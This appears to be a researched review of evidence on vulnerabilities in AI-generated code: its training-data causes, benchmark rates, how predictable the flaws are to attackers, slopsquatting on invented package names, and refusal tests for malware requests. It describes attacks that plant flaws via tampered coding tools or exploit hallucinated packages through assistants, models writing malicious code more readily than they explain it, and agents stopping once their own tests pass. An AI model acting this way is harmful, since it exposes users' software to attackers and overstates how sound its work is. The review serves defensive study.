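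Most of the flagged problems were unrelated to security. Going by the percentages in the study, security problems fell from roughly 5,030 to 2,760, or by about 45%, a smaller improvement than in the headline figures but still a large one. In one example, both copies wrote a function that turns an identification number into a scrambled code. The first used MD5, an outdated method with known weaknesses, and the second used a stronger one.

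Because the researchers changed the data and kept the model and training method the same, the result is good evidence that flawed examples cause some flawed output. However, Semgrep both filtered the training data and graded the results, so the second copy may have improved mainly on the patterns that Semgrep recognizes. The researchers checked 400 of its warnings by hand and judged nearly 98% correct, but this check didn't cover flaws that Semgrep missed. They also cleaned only the data for the additional training. The model had already learned from a much larger body of code that they could not inspect, which may account for some of the remaining problems.

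A smaller experiment offers some support for the same conclusion. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained two copies of a small model, one on about 114,000 Python functions and the other on the same set minus the 6% that a security checker had flagged. They tested both copies on five tasks. On a database task, the first copy wrote code with a security flaw and the second avoided it. Both copies handled one other task safely, and on the remaining three they wrote code too poor to judge. The researchers call this "weak but supporting evidence", which seems fair.

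Other researchers have added flawed examples instead of removing them. Improta and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues, models wrote more vulnerable code as the share of vulnerable training examples rose. That experiment used fewer than 700 functions, selected to imitate deliberate poisoning, so it is weak evidence of how strongly an accidental flaw would affect a model trained on billions of files.

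In *Poison with Style* (2026), researchers further trained models on real vulnerable code from The Stack. For some dangerous types of flaw, including ones that let attackers insert commands into a database or a web page, this did not significantly increase the share of vulnerable output. The researchers credit the models' earlier safety training with keeping that share low. Alternatively, the models may have already seen so many examples of these common flaws that a few more made little difference.

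*SoK* (2025) describes a related test in which researchers put code examples in the request instead of the training data. They gave some models vulnerable examples and others corrected versions. The vulnerable examples caused no statistically significant increase in flaws. This should somewhat reassure a programmer who asks a model to extend an old, flawed project, but a model may respond quite differently to one example in a request than to thousands during training.

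*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers for links between problems in training data and problems in model-written code. Ten of the papers connected vulnerable training examples with insecure output, but they used quite different methods. An audit that finds flawed files in a collection is much weaker evidence than an experiment that retrains a model. The reviewers note that few studies change one property of the data while keeping everything else constant.

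One of the better-controlled experiments in the review was about ordinary errors rather than security. Researchers trained models from scratch with and without code that failed to compile, meaning a computer could not turn it into a working program. With the same model design and amount of training, the model that had not seen the broken code wrote more correct programs. This makes it more plausible that flaws in the first stage of training also matter, though a security flaw is harder to learn to avoid because the program still works.

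### Other reasons models write the flaw

Users often don't say everything they need. Somebody who asks for a file server probably wants to keep visitors inside the shared folder, but may not think to mention it. The Leiden test suggests this explains part of the problem, since requesting security from the start reduced vulnerable answers from 95% to 70%. It can't be the whole explanation, because 70% is still very high.

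Models can evidently detect many mistakes that they still make when writing code, so missing knowledge is not the whole explanation either. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking for secure code reduced the rate of vulnerable answers by only 4 percentage points on average, but when asked to review flawed code, models caught 70 of 89 flaws.

Later training may be partly responsible for this gap. If developers reward programs for passing tests of normal use, the unsafe file server gets the same reward as a safe one. The safe version might even score worse if its extra check contained a bug. Rewards can also favor secure code. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for the specific pieces of code that made a program secure, and vulnerabilities fell substantially. They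 also introduced a new set of repaired examples, so the rewards may not explain the whole improvement.

*SecureForge* (2026) unexpectedly found that harmless requests led to vulnerable code more often than hostile ones. It suggests that developers' safety training may have made models better at resisting malicious users without doing as much to prevent accidental harm.

Models also make mistakes that they are unlikely to have learned from people. Improta and colleagues found that their model often left out the parentheses needed to call a function, or wrote conditionals whose two branches did the same thing. Both mistakes were rare in the human-written training code. Some security flaws may likewise originate in the model, and removing every flawed public example would not prevent those.

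These explanations can all apply to the same file server. Public examples may have made the unsafe version likely, tests of normal use would not have discouraged it, and a prompt that didn't mention security would have done little to steer the model away from it. The experiments are evidence that training data plays a causal role, but they don't show how much of the 95% came from the program posted in 2010.

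## Laboratory tests of how often models write vulnerable code

Researchers measure how often models write vulnerable code by giving them many tasks that have both a safe and an unsafe solution. One task might ask for a function that unpacks an uploaded archive. The simplest solution puts each file at the location listed in the archive. This works for ordinary archives, but it is unsafe because an archive can list locations outside the intended folder. The request usually doesn't mention security, because researchers want to know what a model does when its user doesn't ask for safe code.

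### How researchers check the code

Static analysis needs the fewest resources of any method and can check thousands of programs quickly. However, it raises false alarms and misses flaws that match none of its known bad patterns.

Many recent studies attack the programs instead, as the Leiden team did with its file servers. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists, but these tests tend to undercount flaws, since a different attack might have worked where one failed.

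Experts can also read the code, which is slow but lets them consider the context. In *Poster* (2026), experts made the final decision on every program, with help from static analysis tools and GPT-5.

A program that does nothing is secure, so most newer studies also test whether the code works. Let W be the share of programs that work, and S the share that work and also withstand the study's attacks. The share that work but are vulnerable is W − S. If a programmer keeps any program that works, the chance that it is vulnerable is (W − S) ÷ W. The first figure can rise while the second falls, so they can lead to different conclusions about progress.

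In the best-known early study, *Asleep at the Keyboard*, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, one of the first coding assistants, in 2021 and found that about 40% of its programs were vulnerable. In early user studies summarized in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Perry and colleagues observed that people with an assistant were more likely to write insecure code, while Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference. The assistants in these studies were far weaker than current ones.

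### Results for short functions

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It used CWEval, a set of 119 tasks that each ask for one short function in C, C++, Go, JavaScript or Python. Each model attempted each task 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in all, and automated tests attacked every program.

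Among the developers' newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were vulnerable ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers' smaller, cheaper models did not differ significantly from the flagships in 13 of 22 comparisons. In the other nine, the smaller model was almost always less secure.

Nearly every model failed on log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's activity log, and HTTP response splitting, which lets an attacker alter the reply that a website sends to a browser. A program can prevent both by removing line breaks from the user's input, so the models are probably capable of preventing them. GPT-5 avoided response splitting in more than half of its working programs, but OpenAI's next models lost part of that gain.

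The programming language strongly affected how often some other flaws appeared. When a task required checking a digital signature, 73% of working programs in Go were vulnerable, compared with 4% in Python. The usual Python library will not check a signature until the programmer specifies which method to accept, so the models specified one. The Go programs mostly accepted any method. When a task required loading data in a format called YAML, 80% of working Python programs were vulnerable, because models tended to reuse an unsafe loader that the task had already imported. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none were vulnerable. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models take the shortest path that the language or the request offers.

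C was the worst language for 27 of the 32 models, partly because C programmers have to hand-write protections that take a single call in Python or Go.

### Results for whole applications and real projects

Programmers now ask models for much more than single functions. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had models write the server side of 40 small web applications, each in 14 frameworks across six languages. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code 83% of the time, but only 36% of its applications both worked and withstood the attacks used to test them. By the formula above, about 57% of its working applications were vulnerable.

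Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks in seven programming languages from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task, they removed the code that had contained the flaw, along with varying amounts of the code around it, and asked an agent to rewrite the missing part from a description that didn't mention security. Five of the six agents completed about 90% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 74%. But the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25% of tasks, and the worst, Kimi-K3, did so in 16%.

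The results varied widely by type of weakness:

| Weakness | Attempts that worked and were secure, all six agents |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| Mishandled paths and files | 24.3% |
| Injection of commands or code | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 19.0% |
| Missing access checks | 18.3% |
| Poor checking of input | 14.6% |
| Server tricked into contacting other machines | 2.4% |
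| Exposure of private information | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the knowledge each defense requires. A careful programmer can prevent a memory error by checking sizes in the code at hand, but preventing a leak of private information requires knowing which information is private, and the task description didn't include that. The lowest rates therefore partly reflect this omission by the user. A human contractor might have asked, but the agents had no one to ask during the test.

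Adding a sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 25% to 46%. Even then, the categories for private information and servers contacting other machines remained near the bottom.

The rates in this test are probably worse than those for ordinary new software, for two reasons. First, the researchers favored flaws with large fixes in big projects, and every task came from a place where the original programmers had made a mistake. Second, models may have seen the original code in training. When security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each agent, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its flaw. Claude Fable 5 copied word for word more than any other agent. This is unusually direct evidence that models repeat flawed public code, but they would have less to recall when working on a new project.

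The earlier *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reported a similar gap on 186 tasks from real projects. The agents it tested solved more than half of the tasks but failed over 70% of the security tests.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether the code already in a project affects the security of the code that agents add. They removed the code at 20 places with known memory errors in five C and C++ projects. They then prepared two versions of each project. In one, similar code elsewhere contained the proper safety check, and in the other it mostly did not. Five agents each filled every gap five times in each version. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91 of 100 attempts when the similar code was safe and 42 of 100 when it was unsafe. Across all five agents, the average difference was 35 percentage points.

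This appears to conflict with the experiment in *SoK*, where including vulnerable examples in a request did not significantly increase flaws. The results may differ because the agents in the newer test had to study the surrounding code to do the job. When Sun and colleagues placed unrelated vulnerable applications next to a new one, success fell by only 3 points on average. The 91% figure is probably too high, because the C and C++ tests checked only that the project built and that one known attack failed.

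Sun and colleagues also asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, and the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time, much like the models in *Broken by Default*. To match the rest of the project, the agents may have copied a pattern they could recognize as dangerous.

### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in three of these tests, with very different results:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
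|---|---|
| Short functions (Santos de Moura and colleagues) | 13% of programs worked but were vulnerable |
| Rewritten parts of real projects (Wu and colleagues) | About 64% of attempts worked but were vulnerable |
| Gaps in C and C++ projects, similar code safe (Sun and colleagues) | 9% of attempts failed to build or had the flaw |
| Gaps in C and C++ projects, similar code unsafe (Sun and colleagues) | 58% of attempts failed to build or had the flaw |

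Each of these figures depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose, so averaging them or picking one as the true rate would be a mistake. *Broken by Default* gave seven models 500 requests each and found 56% of the answers vulnerable on average, but 87% for tasks involving integer arithmetic, where a number can grow too large for the space reserved for it. A programmer who rarely writes such code will see far fewer flaws.

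Tests of published code have found vulnerabilities less often than laboratory tests. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) applied static analysis to 7,703 GitHub files whose comments credited an AI tool, usually ChatGPT, and found no security weakness in 88% of them. Much everyday code never handles passwords or input from strangers, and some programmers may have corrected the code before publishing it. But the files date from February 2024 or earlier, and static analysis may have missed many flaws.

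Static analysis tools can miss many flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of Copilot in which the static analysis tool CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of programs, while people reading the same programs found it in 74%. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, which used 81 Python tasks, CodeQL found no instances of six of the twelve weaknesses under study, so the researchers had GPT-4o search for those six. GPT-4o may have found more flaws, but using it made the results depend on another model's judgment.

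False alarms inflate the measured rate. While developing search patterns for *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found that the pattern for path traversal also matched ordinary instructions to load another file, which inflated the count for that flaw about 150-fold until he corrected it. Such an error might go unnoticed in a study that reported only a total.

Testing code by attacking it avoids most false alarms, but some sets of attacks are more thorough than others. Von Arx and colleagues tested the same model-written applications with two sets of attacks, one from human experts and one from an automated system built on GPT-5. The automated set marked more than twice as many applications as insecure, mainly because it included more kinds of attack. The researchers checked all 71 automated attacks by hand and found only one unsound. So one study can report twice as many insecure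 applications as another even if the models wrote identical code.

Studies also differ in whether they count weaknesses or the files that contain them. Schreiber and Tippe found 4,241 weaknesses, or 55 for every 100 files, but only 12 in 100 files contained any, since the flagged files had more than four each on average. The share of flagged files is better for estimating how many files need attention, and the number of weaknesses is better for estimating the amount of repair work.

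Longer programs offer more opportunities for error. Suppose a model makes each security decision correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. A function with one security decision will be vulnerable 5% of the time, while an application with 20 will have at least one flaw 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Program length can't be the full explanation, because agents in the test by Wu and colleagues did not become less secure when they had to write more code. But that test looked only for the original flaw in each case, so any additional mistakes in the longer programs mostly would not have counted.

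### Whether newer models are safer

In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues used the same 119 short tasks as Santos de Moura and colleagues to test four successive versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama. They concluded that security had improved only marginally in GPT and Claude and had stagnated in Llama. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest flagship from each of the seven developers they covered wrote more secure, working code than the oldest.

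The two sets of results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Cannavale and colleagues illustrate the "marginal" improvement with a drop of about 5 points in W − S, but that drop was between two neighboring versions. According to their statistical model, W − S fell by about 22 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 and by about 13 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those are substantial improvements for models released less than two years apart.

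The choice of measure can also hide progress. Google's newer model wrote working code 94% of the time, up from 69% for an older one. The share of all programs that worked but were vulnerable barely changed, from about 31% to 28%, while the share that were both working and secure rose from about 38% to 66%. The chance that a working program was vulnerable fell from about 44% to 30%, so the newer model is clearly safer for people who use only programs that work.

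Cannavale and colleagues count a task as solved if any of ten attempts is both working and secure, so their charts make all the models look better than a typical user would find them. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. This measures what a model can do, but most users take the first answer that works.

The two teams disagree more seriously about open-weight models. Santos de Moura and colleagues found significant improvement in all five open-weight families they tested. They attribute the difference mainly to the other study testing only one open-weight family, Llama. This seems likely, because results varied between families. On cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, DeepSeek's flagship improved sharply while Alibaba's Qwen did not improve at all.

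Progress was uneven for other flaws too. Cannavale and colleagues found that path traversal affected all of GPT-4 Turbo's working programs on the relevant tasks, but at most 18% of GPT-5.2's (their text gives 18%, but their chart shows zero). Llama's rate stayed near 100%. In the larger study, the path traversal rate was still at least 50% for every developer's newest model except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cannavale and colleagues also list SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database, among the flaws on which GPT and Claude differ from Llama, but they give no rates for it.

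Some newer models got worse at particular tasks. Both teams found that recent OpenAI models wrote C or C++ code that could read past the end of a block of memory, a mistake GPT-4o had avoided. Flagship models from three developers also began writing code that treats a user's search text as a complex pattern, which an attacker can design to tie up the computer. But this benchmark tests several weaknesses with only one or two tasks, so a jump from 0% to 100% may mean that a model changed its approach to a single problem.

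Some of the improvement may come from reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI's gap was about 20 points narrower with GPT-5, which reasons, than with GPT-4o, which does not, though the two models differ in many other ways. But reasoning doesn't seem to be necessary, since Cannavale and colleagues still found a large improvement when they turned it off for GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek's models improved without it.

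Some of the measured gains could also come from memorization. CWEval is older than most of the models in the larger study, so its tasks and safe solutions may have been in their training data. Memorization would not explain why nearly all of the models still fail on log injection.

There is less evidence that models have improved on larger tasks. On the web applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced working and secure code 36% of the time, up from about 28% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Short tasks can also overstate how well models avoid a particular flaw. In the study of 32 models, every model family got better at stopping a server from contacting unintended machines, but agents almost never did this in the real projects that Wu and colleagues used.

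Agents can run and revise their code, but this doesn't reliably make it safer. *DualGauge* (2025) found that agents working only from a written description tended to write their own tests and stop once those passed. A stronger assistant may not make its user's code much safer either. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), 159 developers built a login system with paid Gemini, free Gemini or no AI, and the paid version brought no significant security benefit over the free one.

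The most pessimistic claims come from industry. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Wessling, of the security company Veracode, found that 45% of model-written samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better. Veracode and IOActive sell security services, so they benefit when customers worry about their code. Wessling's figure may still be accurate, but the claim of no improvement conflicts with both academic studies of successive models, at least for short functions.

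### Comparison with human programmers

A high rate of flaws doesn't show that models are worse than people. Wu and colleagues' tasks can't be used to compare the two, because human programmers had written vulnerable code in every place the tasks covered.

Kraishan compared coding agents with people working on the same public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. His search patterns flagged a possible security problem in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and 4.6% of the human ones. The agents left passwords in the code less often. Claude Code was an exception to the lower overall rate, with 9.5% of its pull requests flagged, but they were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people. These figures count suspicious code, most of which Kraishan could not confirm as vulnerable, and the search patterns can't detect a missing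 access check. People may also have given the agents easier or less sensitive work.

In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) reached a result less favorable to models. They compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples written by people and three models, including ChatGPT, and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the models' code. The models are now old, but the study shows that whether models' code is more or less vulnerable than people's can depend on the code samples and checks that researchers use.

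Even if agents make fewer mistakes per change, the total number of vulnerabilities could still rise. If agents let a company produce three times as much code with half as many flaws per line, it would have 50% more flaws. Sun and colleagues cite Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code, and note that people review a shrinking share of what agents write.

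## Whether attackers can predict the flaws in model-written software

An attacker who learns which mistakes a model repeats may know what to look for in software that nobody has inspected. Hanqing Zhao, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, argues this in the university's *Bad Vibes*. Because millions of developers use the same models, he says, someone who finds a pattern in one project can scan thousands of others for it.

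Scanning is straightforward when the code is public, as the Leiden team showed by finding copies of the flawed file server on GitHub. But many companies keep their websites' code private, so a visitor can see that a site has a login page and a search box but not how either works. Predictable flaws would help an attacker more against such sites, since a good guess could partly make up for not seeing the code.

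A high rate of vulnerable code doesn't by itself make flaws predictable, because a model that made a different mistake in every program could have the same rate as one that always made the same mistake.

### Guessing hidden flaws from visible features

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), at the Technion, tested how much models repeat their flaws, which they call vulnerability persistence. They had six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, write 1,050 web applications. For each model, the team ran static analysis on some of the applications and recorded which warnings tended to appear with which visible features, such as logging in or uploading a file. It then used these profiles to predict the warnings for other applications from their visible features.

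| Static analysis tool | Applications with at least one correct guess | Same number of random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 69.4% | 10.1% |
| Semgrep | 72.5% | 20.3% |

The test was fairly small, so the true rate for CodeQL could plausibly be from about 60% to 78%, but even about 60% is far above random guessing.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because someone who always guessed the most common warnings would beat it without looking at a site's features. To check for this, the team removed the three most common Semgrep warnings from both the guesses and the answers. The profiles still produced at least one correct guess for 63.6% of the remaining applications, compared with 18.3% for random guesses, so a few very common warnings can't explain the result. The team did not report a comparison with an experienced attacker, who would already know roughly which flaws a login page tends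 to have.

The profiles worked almost as well on unfamiliar kinds of application. When the team built a profile without one category, such as online shops, the average CodeQL rate fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 84% to 81% for GPT-5.2. This is good evidence that models have some coding habits that don't depend on the kind of application.

Kordonsky and colleagues also argue for general habits on the grounds that patterns found in one category turned up in other categories more often than they recurred within their own, by about 18 percentage points on average. This comparison is less convincing because the criterion for transfer was easier to meet. A pattern counted as recurring within a category only if it appeared in at least two of that category's applications, but it counted as transferring if it had a single match anywhere in the other four categories, which together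 contained about four times as many applications.

Models also produced the same flaws repeatedly less often than the headline results might suggest. The team worded each request in five ways and recorded every combination of a feature and a flaw in the five resulting applications. Only 12% of these combinations appeared more than once for Grok, and 36% for Composer, a model from the coding company Cursor. The other models fell in between. The guesses could still succeed often because an attacker who names several likely flaws needs only one to be right.

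### What the guesses are worth to an attacker

A list of guesses is less useful if most of them are wrong. The average list for CodeQL had 4.86 entries. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest precision, meaning the share of guesses that matched a warning, at 54.4%, and GPT-5.2 came second with 36.2%. The team also checked a sample of warnings by hand and judged 82% of CodeQL's to be genuine. Multiplying these averages gives a rough idea of what an attacker would get for one application:

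| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Guesses that match a warning | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Guesses that match nothing | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Matches that are genuine flaws | 2.2 | 1.4 |

An attacker could test five guesses by hand, so the list would be useful. But the other four models had lower precision than GPT-5.2, and even a real flaw may not lead to a break-in. It may be in code that outsiders can't reach, or be fairly minor, like a missing limit on how often a visitor can send requests. Kordonsky and colleagues describe a correct guess as a match with a scanner warning, not as proof that an attacker could take over the site.

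Using the same tools to build the profiles and grade the guesses may also have raised the scores. If a tool always flags a harmless habit of a model as a flaw, the profile will predict that false alarm, and the prediction will count as correct. The team also seems to have left out applications that had no warnings, since some of its percentages are impossible for the number of applications in each group. A real attacker wouldn't know which sites to leave out.

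The attacker's guesses are also more accurate if the attacker knows which model wrote the site. When the team deliberately used another model's profile, the share of Semgrep warnings that the guesses covered fell by an average of 16.4 points, from about 62% to 46%. This shows that the profiles captured real differences between models. But an attacker with the wrong profile would still keep roughly three-quarters of the benefit, presumably because models share many of the same flaws.

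Real websites would probably be harder to predict than the test applications. Programmers edit what a model writes and may use several models on one project. Developers also replace their models every few months, and newer versions have dropped some flaws and picked up others, so a profile could soon go out of date. The researchers identified each application's features from its source code, which a real attacker would not have. They checked by hand that a visitor could identify the same features, but a visitor might still miss some.

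It is unclear how much predicting flaws would add to what attackers can already do. Automated tools let them try many attacks on a site with little effort, so a short list of likely flaws might mainly help them save time and attract less attention. The site's owner could use the same list, and has an advantage because they can read the code and find out which model wrote it.

Attackers could also plant flaws instead of predicting them, by tampering with a programmer's coding tool. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this attack in *Beware EviLLM*, and 7 of 8 participants in one test and 10 of 13 in the other did not notice the planted flaws.

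### Invented package names

Models also sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, an error that an attacker could predict more precisely. Programmers download packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Trying to download a nonexistent package usually fails, but anyone can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews uploads from newcomers. If a criminal has put malware under the invented name, a programmer or agent that follows the model's advice will install it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

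In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name.

Spracklen and colleagues had tested 16 older models on the same questions. Invented names made up an average of 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 3.6% for the best of them, which is close to the best result in Churilov's test. The average for open models was 21.7%, far above the 4.8% that Churilov measured for DeepSeek V3.2. But DeepSeek was the only open-weight model he tested, and smaller ones may still do much worse.

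The newer models may also have seen these questions during training, because Spracklen and colleagues had published them. That would make the 2026 rates look better than they should. On the other hand, an agent that looks up a package before installing it could avoid many of these errors, and Churilov did not test agents.

The models often invented the same package names. Of the 2,282 different names they invented, 104 came from all five models. These 104 were less than 5% of the names but accounted for 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages. An attacker who registered a package under one of these names might therefore reach users of several companies' models.

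Any one programmer will rarely see a particular invented name, even a popular one. Churilov counted 2,699 mentions of the 104 names in about 200,000 answers, so the average name came up about once in 7,700 answers. But if programmers asked a million similar questions a day, models would recommend each name about 130 times a day on average.

Churilov suggests that part of the cause is that public tutorials and documentation refer to a package by an informal name, and several model developers train on these texts. If so, the models have again learned a mistake from public examples, though a tutorial's readers might have understood which package its author meant.

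Outsiders can register only some of the 104 names. Four of the 16 JavaScript names belong to a section of npm that one organization controls, and PyPI blocks some Python names. Churilov does not give a current count of the available Python names.

Checking that a package exists is not a complete defense, because someone may already have registered the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Their detector flagged no names in 76% of runs. About half of the names it did flag already belonged to PyPI packages that they describe as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

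Some of those names may have been correct, however. One of their examples, "faiss", is the name programmers use in code for a genuine package that has a longer name on PyPI. Churilov had mistakenly counted such names as wrong in earlier versions of his study, and correcting this was the main reason his rates fell by about a fifth. A program that refers to "faiss" may be fine, but someone who tries to install a package under that name could get the lookalike.

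### Whether criminals register the invented names

Security researchers have shown that people and agents install packages whose names models invented. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered a nonexistent JavaScript package that coding agents kept recommending. Within weeks, 237 GitHub projects had downloaded it, according to the Chinese-language news article *幽靈依賴* ("Phantom Dependencies"; 張, 2026). In July, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that researchers had used invented names to run code of their choice through popular AI assistants.

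There is much less evidence of criminals doing this. When Churilov checked the registries in November 2026, 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, had been registered since the spring. One of the 25 packages had contained malware. Two were empty, and one of those was openly a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, which could belong to criminals, researchers, or programmers who chose the name by coincidence.

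Churilov's list of 104 names that all five models invented provided another, unintended test, because it had been public online for six months, which should have made a criminal's work easier. Only one of the 104 names was among the 25 registrations, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. But few people may have noticed the list, since one copy had only 20 downloads. The comparison was also too small to reliably detect an increase from 1% to anything below about 10%.

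At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries removed before the test. Models can therefore recommend dangerous names, but criminals did not necessarily get those names from models. Attackers were registering misspellings of popular packages long before language models could write code. More than half of the 104 shared names differ from a real package by a single character, so a criminal could have chosen such a name to catch human typing errors.

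The same doubt applies to a larger campaign in August 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reported that attackers had published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. The packages installed programs to control the victim's computer remotely and steal data. Their names were plausible, as names invented by models often are, but this alone does not show that a model had suggested them.

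### Published vulnerabilities that came from AI tools

Zhao's group at Georgia Tech built a public tracker to find out how often model-written flaws reach real software. For each published vulnerability, the tracker finds the fix, then works back through the project's history to find the change that introduced the vulnerability. If that change carries the signature of an AI coding tool, a language model checks whether the change caused the vulnerability.

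Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 such vulnerabilities among 46,831 security advisories from May 2025 to March 24, 2026. It rated 43 of them high or critical. They include a path traversal flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. The tracker attributes that flaw to Claude Code.

The ratio of 78 to 46,831, about 0.2%, badly understates the share that came from AI. The group could trace a correction for only 24% of the advisories, and many AI tools leave no signature. The Vibe Security Radar also can't cover software with private code. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao said that the group's count was a lower bound and should not be treated as a ratio. He said OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but the group could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI were gone.

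InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. The rise doesn't show that models were writing worse code, because programmers were also using these tools more and giving them larger jobs. A single heavily examined project can also raise the total. OpenClaw accounted for five of the ten most recent entries on the tracker in late March.

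The tracker is also weak evidence of predictability. It shows that AI tools introduced particular flaws, but the group has not published a count of how often the same flaw appears in unrelated projects. Zhao's claim that an attacker could find one pattern and scan for it everywhere is plausible, especially given the Technion results, but 78 separate vulnerabilities are not enough to prove it.

### Evidence of exploitation

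There is little public evidence that attackers have exploited flaws in model-written code. Zhao says that the flaws his group found lead to breaches, but Georgia Tech does not name a breach. Many published vulnerabilities have never been attacked.

Pizzey's *AI Vibe Coding* describes a case at the security company Intruder, which used AI to build a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks. A few weeks later, staff noticed a strange folder name in the records. The program was supposed to name each folder after a visitor's internet address, but it accepted an address that the visitor could forge, and an attacker had sent an attack string in place of an address. This gave the attacker some control over the program but caused no major harm, and the server had no connection to Intruder's sensitive systems.

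The attacker may not have known or cared that a model wrote the code. Pizzey says that Intruder's testers often find this type of flaw in other companies' software, so attackers would have reason to try it on many sites. The case shows that an attacker reached a flaw in model-written code, but not that anyone predicted the flaw from how a model tends to write code.

More cases probably exist. Pizzey points out that few companies discuss their vulnerabilities openly, and even fewer would admit AI had caused one. Investigators may also be unable to tell whether AI caused a vulnerability if the code carries no signature.

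Intruder's staff had looked over the code before using it, and an experienced security tester missed the flaw. Pizzey blames complacency, since people watch an automated process less carefully than their own work. Two static analysis tools, including Semgrep, also failed to flag the flaw, so a profile built from Semgrep's warnings, like those in the Technion study, would probably not have predicted it.

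## Laboratory tests of requests for malware and exploits

Researchers study deliberate misuse by asking models for malware or having them attack vulnerable programs in isolated environments. Accounts of these experiments often fail to separate whether the model refuses, whether its code works, and whether its help matters to the person asking. A model might agree to write ransomware but produce a program that crashes, or it might write a working exploit for an expert who could have written one in an afternoon.

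### How often models refuse

Researchers measure refusals by giving models a list of malicious requests and counting how many they decline. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 such lists, which range from 100 to 12,662 requests. Some contain single direct requests, some spread a request over a conversation, and some give an agent a task to carry out. The paper does not average the refusal rates because the lists measure different things.

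Many lists of test requests mix questions about malware with requests for it. One person might ask how a keylogger works (a program that secretly records what someone types), and another might ask the model to write one. Young and Moody put matched requests of both kinds to 13 models that specialize in programming. The models declined nearly all the requests for information but fewer of the requests for code, and the gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. This seems backwards, since a working program helps an attacker more than an explanation does. Perhaps training a model to complete programming tasks also makes it more likely to complete harmful ones, but the comparison can't confirm that.

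The mix of requests in a test can greatly change the overall refusal rate. A model that refuses 95% of questions and 40% of requests for code would refuse 84% of a list that is four-fifths questions, but only 51% of a list that is four-fifths requests for code.

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) tries to fix this by separating the two kinds in a set of 1,554 prompts. A panel of five models from different companies sorted the prompts. This method is cheap and repeatable, but the models may share blind spots. Young and Moody complain that researchers in this field seldom check such labels against human judgment. None of the 13 lists came with the usual statistic for how well several raters agree on what counts as a refusal. Whether a response is a refusal isn't always obvious, because a model might write most of a program and leave out the harmful part.

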